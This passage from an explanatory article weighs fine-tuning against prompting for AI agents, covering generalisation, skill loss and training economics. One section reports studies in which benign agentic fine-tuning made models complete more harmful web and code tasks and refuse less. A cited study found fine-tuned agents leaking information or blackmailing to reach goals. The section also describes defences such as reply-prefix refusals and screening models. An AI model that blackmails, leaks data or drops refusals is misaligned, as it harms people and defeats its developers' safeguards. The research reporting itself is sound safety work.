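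Other researchers still find that reinforcement learning and SFT change the inside of a model differently. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) confirms that reinforcement learning changes the base model's representations less than SFT does, and identifies a small set of internal features behind the transfer. Switching them off made the model trained with reinforcement learning worse, and strengthening them helped base models generalise, including to unseen tasks. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that take images as input, tries to close the generalisation gap by filtering the SFT data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) adds that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities rather than whether it gains new ones.

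For agents, the evidence favours RFT by default, since it held up better in most of the tests with changed tools and harnesses. But the choice of method matters less than the slogan suggests. SFT is risky when all the training uses one fixed prompt, and a team can avoid this by varying the prompts. RFT doesn't guarantee transfer either, since the BabyAI agent's performance collapsed in WebShop.

### Losing general skills

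Narrow training can make a model worse at tasks that have nothing to do with agents. Song and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, where it scored 48.3. After agent training with no general conversations mixed in, it scored 23.1, about what guessing among four options would give. Its score for ordinary conversation fell from 6.2 to 2.6 out of 10. Song and colleagues think the model had overfitted to the agent format and could hardly reply in any other way, so it probably still had some of its knowledge.

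Making general conversations 10% of the training data fixed this problem, and the model then scored 47.7 on MMLU and 6.1 in conversation. It also did better on new agent tasks, though larger shares of conversation made those results much worse. When Chen and colleagues mixed conversations and agent data in equal parts, their 7-billion-parameter model lost almost no general ability. It scored 49.7 on MMLU, compared with 50.0 for one trained on the general data alone, and was slightly better at mathematics and programming.

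A refund agent may never need to know history or chemistry, so some forgetting is harmless. But it needs to understand an angry customer who writes in an unexpected way, and a test with only refund cases in the usual format may not show that it has lost this ability.

### Losing the refusal of harmful requests

Model makers train their models to refuse requests such as writing malware. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless work can accidentally weaken that training. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested this with SFT on ordinary trajectories of web browsing and programming, using only programming for the closed models. They then gave the agents harmful tasks, including spreading misinformation online and running dangerous code. The table shows percentages before and after training.

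| Model | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful code tasks completed | Harmful code tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 23.8 → 61.9 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4 9B (open) | 27.0 → 54.0 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (open) | 14.3 → 57.1 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (closed) | | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

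Every model completed more harmful tasks after training. Part of the increase comes from skill, because an agent that can't operate a website can't misuse one. Refusal rates are a better measure of willingness. They fell for all five models on code tasks, though only slightly for GPT-4o mini. On web tasks, Llama's refusal rate fell from 31.7% to 7.9%, but GLM's rose slightly and Qwen's rose from 3.2% to 12.7%. Qwen still became four times as likely to complete a harmful web task.

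Hahm and colleagues trace much of the effect to the first few words of the reply. The original Llama began every refusal on the web tasks with "I cannot". After training on thousands of trajectories in which every reply starts with an action, the model gives those words very little probability. As with impossible tasks, the training examples never show the agent declining. A shop that trains only on honest refunds may end up with an agent too willing to send a refund to a stranger's card when someone asks.

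Fine-tuning carries this risk whether the model is open or closed. Prompting a closed model leaves its safety training in place, but that training may be limited. Gemini 2.0 Flash completed half of the harmful code tasks before fine-tuning.

Removing harmful actions from the training data may not prevent a fine-tuned agent from acting harmfully in other environments. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic tool-use trajectories, then tested it in scenarios where it could leak information or blackmail someone to serve a goal. Training on trajectories that were harmless from the start raised the rate of these behaviours to 15.5%. A dataset that had contained harmful actions raised it further, and filtering them out didn't meaningfully help. The effect appeared only in specific settings, so an ordinary safety test could miss it.

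Hahm and colleagues' remedy, PING, relies on the influence of a reply's opening words and needs no retraining. The harness writes the start of the agent's reply, and the model continues from there. Starting every reply with "I can't" made the Llama agent refuse all the harmful web tasks, but it also cut its success on ordinary web tasks from 22.4% to 10.3%. To find a better opening, PING has a language model propose candidates, and a program scores each one on a few harmless and harmful tasks. The language model then uses the best ones to propose more, for 100 candidates in all.

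The openings PING found raised refusals by an average of 68 points on web tasks and 45 points on code tasks, and lowered success on ordinary tasks by about 2 points. PING did better than adding safety instructions or examples of refusals to the prompt.

Writing the start of the reply is easy with an open model but wasn't possible with the closed ones, so for those Hahm and colleagues added text to the end of the user's request. This raised Gemini's refusal rate on harmful code tasks to 69.5%. With the Llama web agent, adding text to the end of the request produced refusals only 14.3% of the time, compared with 79.4% when the text began the reply.

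A separate model can also screen requests, either in place of PING or alongside it. The Llama agent refused 12.2% of harmful code tasks with the screening model WildGuard alone, 35.6% with PING alone, and 39.1% with both.

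## When is fine-tuning worth the money and the upkeep?

A tuned open model can be a better buy than a closed one even if it scores lower, because it often costs far less to run. The acceptable gap in scores depends mainly on how much a failed task costs.

### The cost of one task

The expected cost of giving one task to an agent is

c + (1 − s) · L

where c is the cost of running the agent on the task, s is its success rate, and L is the loss from a failure, such as the wages of the person who redoes the work. Suppose an agent costs 10 cents per refund, succeeds 65% of the time, and leaves $5 of staff work behind each failure. Each refund then costs 0.10 + 0.35 × 5 = $1.85, and nearly all of that comes from the failures.

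Cursor's July 2026 figures allow a real comparison, because Cursor lists an average cost per task beside each CursorBench score. Composer 2.5, the tuned model, scored 63.2% at $0.55 per task. Claude Fable 5 at its highest effort setting scored 72.9% at $18.02. Epoch AI describes the score as a measure of correctness, so treating it as a success rate is only an approximation. On that reading, Composer costs 0.55 + 0.368L per task and Fable costs 18.02 + 0.271L. The two are equal when

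L = (18.02 − 0.55) / (0.729 − 0.632) ≈ $180

Fable at full effort is therefore worth its price when a failure costs more than about $180, which is two hours of a programmer's time at $90 an hour. Many failed coding tasks cost more than that, especially when customers are the first to notice the failure.

Medium effort is a better comparison than the highest setting. Fable 5 scored 69.8% at $8.27 there, and it is cheaper overall than Composer once a failure costs more than $117. The highest setting is the cheapest choice only when a failure costs more than about $475.

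These thresholds are sensitive to small errors in the scores. If the true difference between Composer and Fable at full effort were 7 points instead of 9.7, the $180 threshold would rise to $250. An outside test gives a threshold of a similar order of magnitude, about $92. In that test, Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026), the fast version of Composer trailed Claude Opus 4.7 by 4 points and cost $3.66 less per task.

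Cursor calculates these costs from published prices, so Composer's $0.55 is what a customer pays. A company that trains its own model pays for the machines instead, including when they are idle.

### Paying back the training

Training adds a fixed cost, F, that a prompted model doesn't have. Each task then has to earn some of it back. Writing t for the tuned model and p for the prompted one, the saving per task is

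D = (cₚ − cₜ) + (sₜ − sₚ) · L

and the tuned model breaks even after N = F / D tasks. If D is negative, more tasks only make the loss bigger.

The next table applies this to Composer's July figures. For each size of loss, it compares Composer with whichever general-purpose closed model was cheapest overall. The two fixed costs come from Thomson Reuters, whose project is described below, so the last two columns show only the rough scale.

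| Loss per failure | Composer 2.5, per task | Cheapest closed model, per task | Saving | Tasks to recover $450,000 | Tasks to recover $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $4.23 | $6.30 (GPT-5.5, medium) | $2.07 | 217,000 | 19 million |
| $50 | $18.95 | $22.22 (GPT-5.5, extra high) | $3.27 | 138,000 | 12 million |
| $100 | $37.35 | $38.47 (Fable 5, medium) | $1.12 | 402,000 | 36 million |
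| $150 | $55.75 | $53.57 (Fable 5, medium) | −$2.18 | never | never |

Comparing a trained model with the wrong closed model makes training look much better than it is. If each failure loses $50, Composer saves $12.62 per task against Fable 5 at full effort and recovers $450,000 after only 36,000 tasks. But a sensible buyer facing that loss wouldn't have used Fable at full effort, and recovering the money against GPT-5.5 takes almost four times as many tasks.

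### What Thomson Reuters spent

Thomson Reuters has published unusually full cost figures for a company training its own model, Thomson, which starts from the open Qwen3.5-397B. *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, puts the final training run at under $450,000 for three weeks of GPU time, and the whole development at about $40 million, including staff, computing, legal experts and outside vendors. The final run was about 1% of the total.

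Neither number is quite the right F for a company planning the same thing. Most of the $40 million went on reusable research and infrastructure, and once that existed, the team went from its first experiments with Qwen3.5 to a finished model in three months. The team never exceeded three dozen people. If 36 people cost $300,000 a year each, three months of their time comes to $2.7 million, six times the GPU bill for the final run. A second model might therefore cost a few million dollars, but a first one costs far more because the team has to find out what works.

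The results look much like those of other tuned models. The table gives average scores from the researchers' own tests, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the closed model. GLM-5.2, an open model tested without further training, came out in June 2026, two months before Thomson Reuters launched Thomson.

| Tests | Qwen3.5 (base) | Thomson | Lift | Opus 4.8 | Gap | GLM-5.2, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
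| Legal, average of ten | 73.3 | 78.4 | 5.1 | 78.3 | 5.0 | 78.1 |
| Legal agent tasks (one of the ten) | 70.6 | 85.7 | 15.1 | 86.9 | 16.3 | 84.6 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | −4.0 | 57.4 | 13.5 | 56.0 |
| All 24 tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 5.5 | 79.5 | 6.5 | 77.2 |

The training closed the model's gap to Opus 4.8 on legal work but made the model worse at coding, which Thomson hadn't targeted. As the last column shows, a company that had waited for GLM-5.2 would have come within about a point of Thomson on legal work, and well ahead of it on coding, without training anything.

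Thomson did better in a blind study of more than 3,000 conversations. On legal questions, experts preferred its answer 57% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol's 33% of the time. But Thomson could search the company's legal databases, while its rivals could search only the open web. A closed model with access to the same databases might have made up much of the difference, so the study is better evidence that the databases helped than that the training did.

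Volume is the stronger argument for the project. Thomson's first use is in a feature that, according to Thomson Reuters, checks up to 10,000 documents against up to 100 questions at once. A review of the maximum size produces a million answers. If Thomson saved one cent per answer compared with a closed model, each review of that size would save $10,000, and 4,000 of them would recover the $40 million.

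That is still a lot of reviews, and Thomson handles only 5% to 10% of the AI work in the company's legal product. Suppose it does that work for 80% less than a closed model would charge. To save $20 million a year and recover the cost in two years, the product's whole AI workload would have to cost $250 million to $500 million a year at closed-model prices. That seems too much for one legal assistant. The company presumably also expects to use Thomson more widely and to get some value from owning it besides the savings.

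### Smaller teams

Small teams rarely publish what they spend. Lorica reports that C3 AI credits a small data-science group for its models, but gives no dollar figure. C3 AI already had private code, documentation, user feedback and its own tests, which another team might have to pay for.

Raoof and colleagues' final training run took about five hours on 24 machines. At an assumed $30 an hour per machine, that is about $3,600, not counting the more than 100 experiments that came before it. Microsoft spent about $1 on each of the 145,603 browsing trajectories it used for Fara-7B, or about $146,000 for the data alone. Reddit paid Amazon for Nova Forge, a managed service that supplies partly trained models and the tools to continue training them. Lorica links to a CNBC report that put the price at $100,000 a year.

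Suppose the kettle shop's tuned model handles 70% of refunds correctly at 2 cents per attempt, the closed model handles 65% correctly at 10 cents, and each failure costs $5. The tuned model then saves 33 cents per refund. At 300 refunds a day, a $20,000 training project pays for itself in about 200 days. A $100,000 project takes nearly three years, and no tuned model is likely to stay ahead of closed models for that long.

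### How long a tuned model lasts

Composer 2.5 came out in May 2026, and Cursor has since tested it against newer models on successive versions of CursorBench. In each version, one closed model was the first to become worth its price as failures get more expensive. The table leaves out Grok 4.5, whose training data included some of Cursor's code.

| CursorBench version | Composer 2.5 | First closed model worth its price | Worth it when a failure costs over |
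|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (early July) | 63.2% at $0.55 | Fable 5, medium: 69.8% at $8.27 | $117 |
| 3.2 (late July) | 56.1% at $0.44 | GPT-5.6 Terra, maximum: 64.9% at $2.89 | $28 |
| 4.0 (early November) | 27.7% at $0.68 | Haiku 5.5, medium: 36.9% at $0.17 | $0 |

Composer was the cheapest model in Cursor's table and one of the better ones, but in under six months it was no longer worth its price. In the November table, eleven entries scored higher and cost less. One was DeepSeek's open V4.1 Flash, which scored 44.9% at $0.60 on its lowest effort setting without any training by Cursor. By December, Composer was no longer in the table.

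Cursor also changed the test, adding long tasks in version 4.0 that Composer hadn't trained for, so some of the decline comes from harder tasks. The decline still counts against the tuned model, because customers' requests also change, and once people trust an agent with small jobs they start giving it bigger ones.

Closed models get cheaper too. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Fable 5.1 on programming tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails the day after its release. It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs for $75 in total, while Fable 5 had succeeded in 57 for $146. A company that prompts Fable gets that saving by changing a model name and rerunning its tests, but a company with a tuned model does not.

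The shop's calculation changes in the same way. If a new closed model handles 75% of refunds at the old price, the tuned model goes from saving 33 cents per refund to losing 17 cents. If that happens four months after the shop spent its $20,000, the shop will have recovered about $12,000.

A team then has to train again, either from its own last model or from a better open one. Chen and colleagues expect to take the first approach with later generations of Thomson. It preserves the earlier training but misses any improvements in open models since then. C3 AI has taken the second approach over five generations. This approach keeps the data, tests and training software but discards the old weights, which is why Lorica thinks the system for producing models matters more than any one model.

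Adapting a fine-tuned agent to new tools is a smaller job, since the team can add new trajectories and continue training. But tools change without warning, and the agent may do badly until the new version is ready. After each round of training, the team also has to check for side effects such as lost general skills and weaker refusals. A prompted agent usually needs only a new tool description, followed by testing.

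### The risk of renting

The formula leaves out the risk that a closed model's owner will change the terms. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, Cursor's contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. In August 2026, OpenAI used that right, proposing to end supply on 12 November and refusing to provide future models in the meantime. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. The cut-off has since been delayed, but under the original date, a product that ran only on OpenAI's models would have had eleven weeks to replace them.

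Most customers face a milder version, in which the owner retires an old model for everybody, as OpenAI is about to do with GPT-5. A company can run a tuned open model for as long as it has machines to run it on.

Prices also change. The CursorBench change log records adjusted prices for four closed models between late July and early November, but not whether they rose or fell. Rajeev Singh, who runs the software company Smartsheet, said in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) that most software vendors are probably considering open models as a hedge against volatile prices. His own company still mostly uses models from Anthropic and Amazon.

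Each request to a closed model sends the customer's text to another company's servers. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that heavily regulated businesses, such as banks and hospitals, are among the most interested in open models because they need to keep data on their own systems. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* reports that Thomson Reuters licenses its models to companies that run them on their own hardware, so sensitive documents stay in-house. Thomson Reuters still depends on Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models for some of the work in its own legal product.

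A company can put a rough price on these risks. If there is a 10% chance each year of a $200,000 emergency switch, the expected cost is $20,000 a year. For a shop that handles 300 refunds a day, that adds 18 cents to each refund, about half of what the tuned model saved in the earlier example.

But these are reasons to use an open model, whether or not it is fine-tuned. An untuned open model is just as safe from withdrawal and keeps data just as private. It may even be easier to replace, since the company hasn't invested in tuning it. Fine-tuning is worthwhile only if the untuned model isn't good enough.

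Open models have risks too. A developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, but it can withhold the next version or release only part of it, as Alibaba did with the text-only Qwen3.8-Max. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Harman Kaur of the security company Tanium told Kulp that she wasn't sure she wanted to offer them to customers. Setting up a model safely also takes work before it can handle any requests.

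Developers have moved towards open models anyway. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) cites figures from the hosting company Vercel, where the open-weight share of AI traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Those are shares of tokens, so they overstate cheap models' share of spending. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense platform Ramp, told Kulp that business spending on open models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate, though not fast enough for Chinese developers to threaten the leading labs much. Gillin also found that large companies were keeping their closed models and moving the easier work elsewhere.

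### Using both

A company doesn't have to send every task to the same model. The simplest arrangement is to try the cheap model first and call the expensive one only when it fails. With Cursor's July figures, running Composer on every task and Fable 5 at full effort on Composer's failures would cost

0.55 + 0.368 × 18.02 ≈ $7.18

per task, compared with $18.02 for Fable alone. If Fable can solve a task, then either Composer solves it first or Fable solves it afterwards, so the pair should do at least as well as Fable, give or take some luck between runs. The catch is that something has to recognise Composer's failures. A shop can check whether a refund went through, but a plausible bug fix that is subtly wrong will get past many tests.

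The other arrangement divides the work in advance. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes how Cursor had large groups of agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Planner agents split the goal into smaller and smaller pieces, and worker agents each wrote the code for one piece, with no agent doing both. This keeps each agent's context short, because planners don't need the coding details and workers don't need the whole project.

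The swarm had no access to the original code or the internet, and nobody told it about the database test suite that Cursor used for grading. After four hours, the four combinations of models had passed between 73% and 85% of the tests. All four eventually passed every test, but their costs were very different. The table also includes two runs that Lin graded only informally. Their costs come from Cursor's chart, as reported in The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

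| Planner | Worker | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 (informal grading) | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 (informal grading) | $20,057 |

Composer's work in the cheapest run cost $411, compared with $9,373 for the GPT-5.5 workers. The number of tokens probably explains at least as much of this gap as the price per token, although The Decoder attributes it almost entirely to price. By its own figures, the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens in all and the cheapest run used 2.6 billion. The runs with Opus as planner make a fairer comparison. In those, replacing Opus with Composer as the worker cut the bill by about three quarters.

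A better planner didn't save money. Fable 5's planning cost slightly less than Opus's, but its Composer workers used several times as many tokens. Judging from the totals, those workers cost more than $1,300, over three times as much as the workers under Opus. Lin doesn't fully explain why. Fable may have left more for the workers to figure out, in which case the wording of the plan matters as much as the planner's ability.

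SQLite is close to an ideal job for this method because its manual describes in detail what the program should do, and a planner can turn that into precise instructions. Most companies' projects start with a much vaguer description. Kasnesis and colleagues found the same division of work useful on a small scale. Their home-automation agent did as well when Sonnet 5 handled only planning and code as when it handled everything.

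None of Cursor's runs used an untuned cheap model as the worker, so the experiment doesn't show that the worker needs fine-tuning. In July, Composer was the obvious choice because nothing else on Cursor's list cost as little. By November, Haiku 5.5 cost a quarter as much per task and scored higher. A team building the same swarm could probably have used it without any training.
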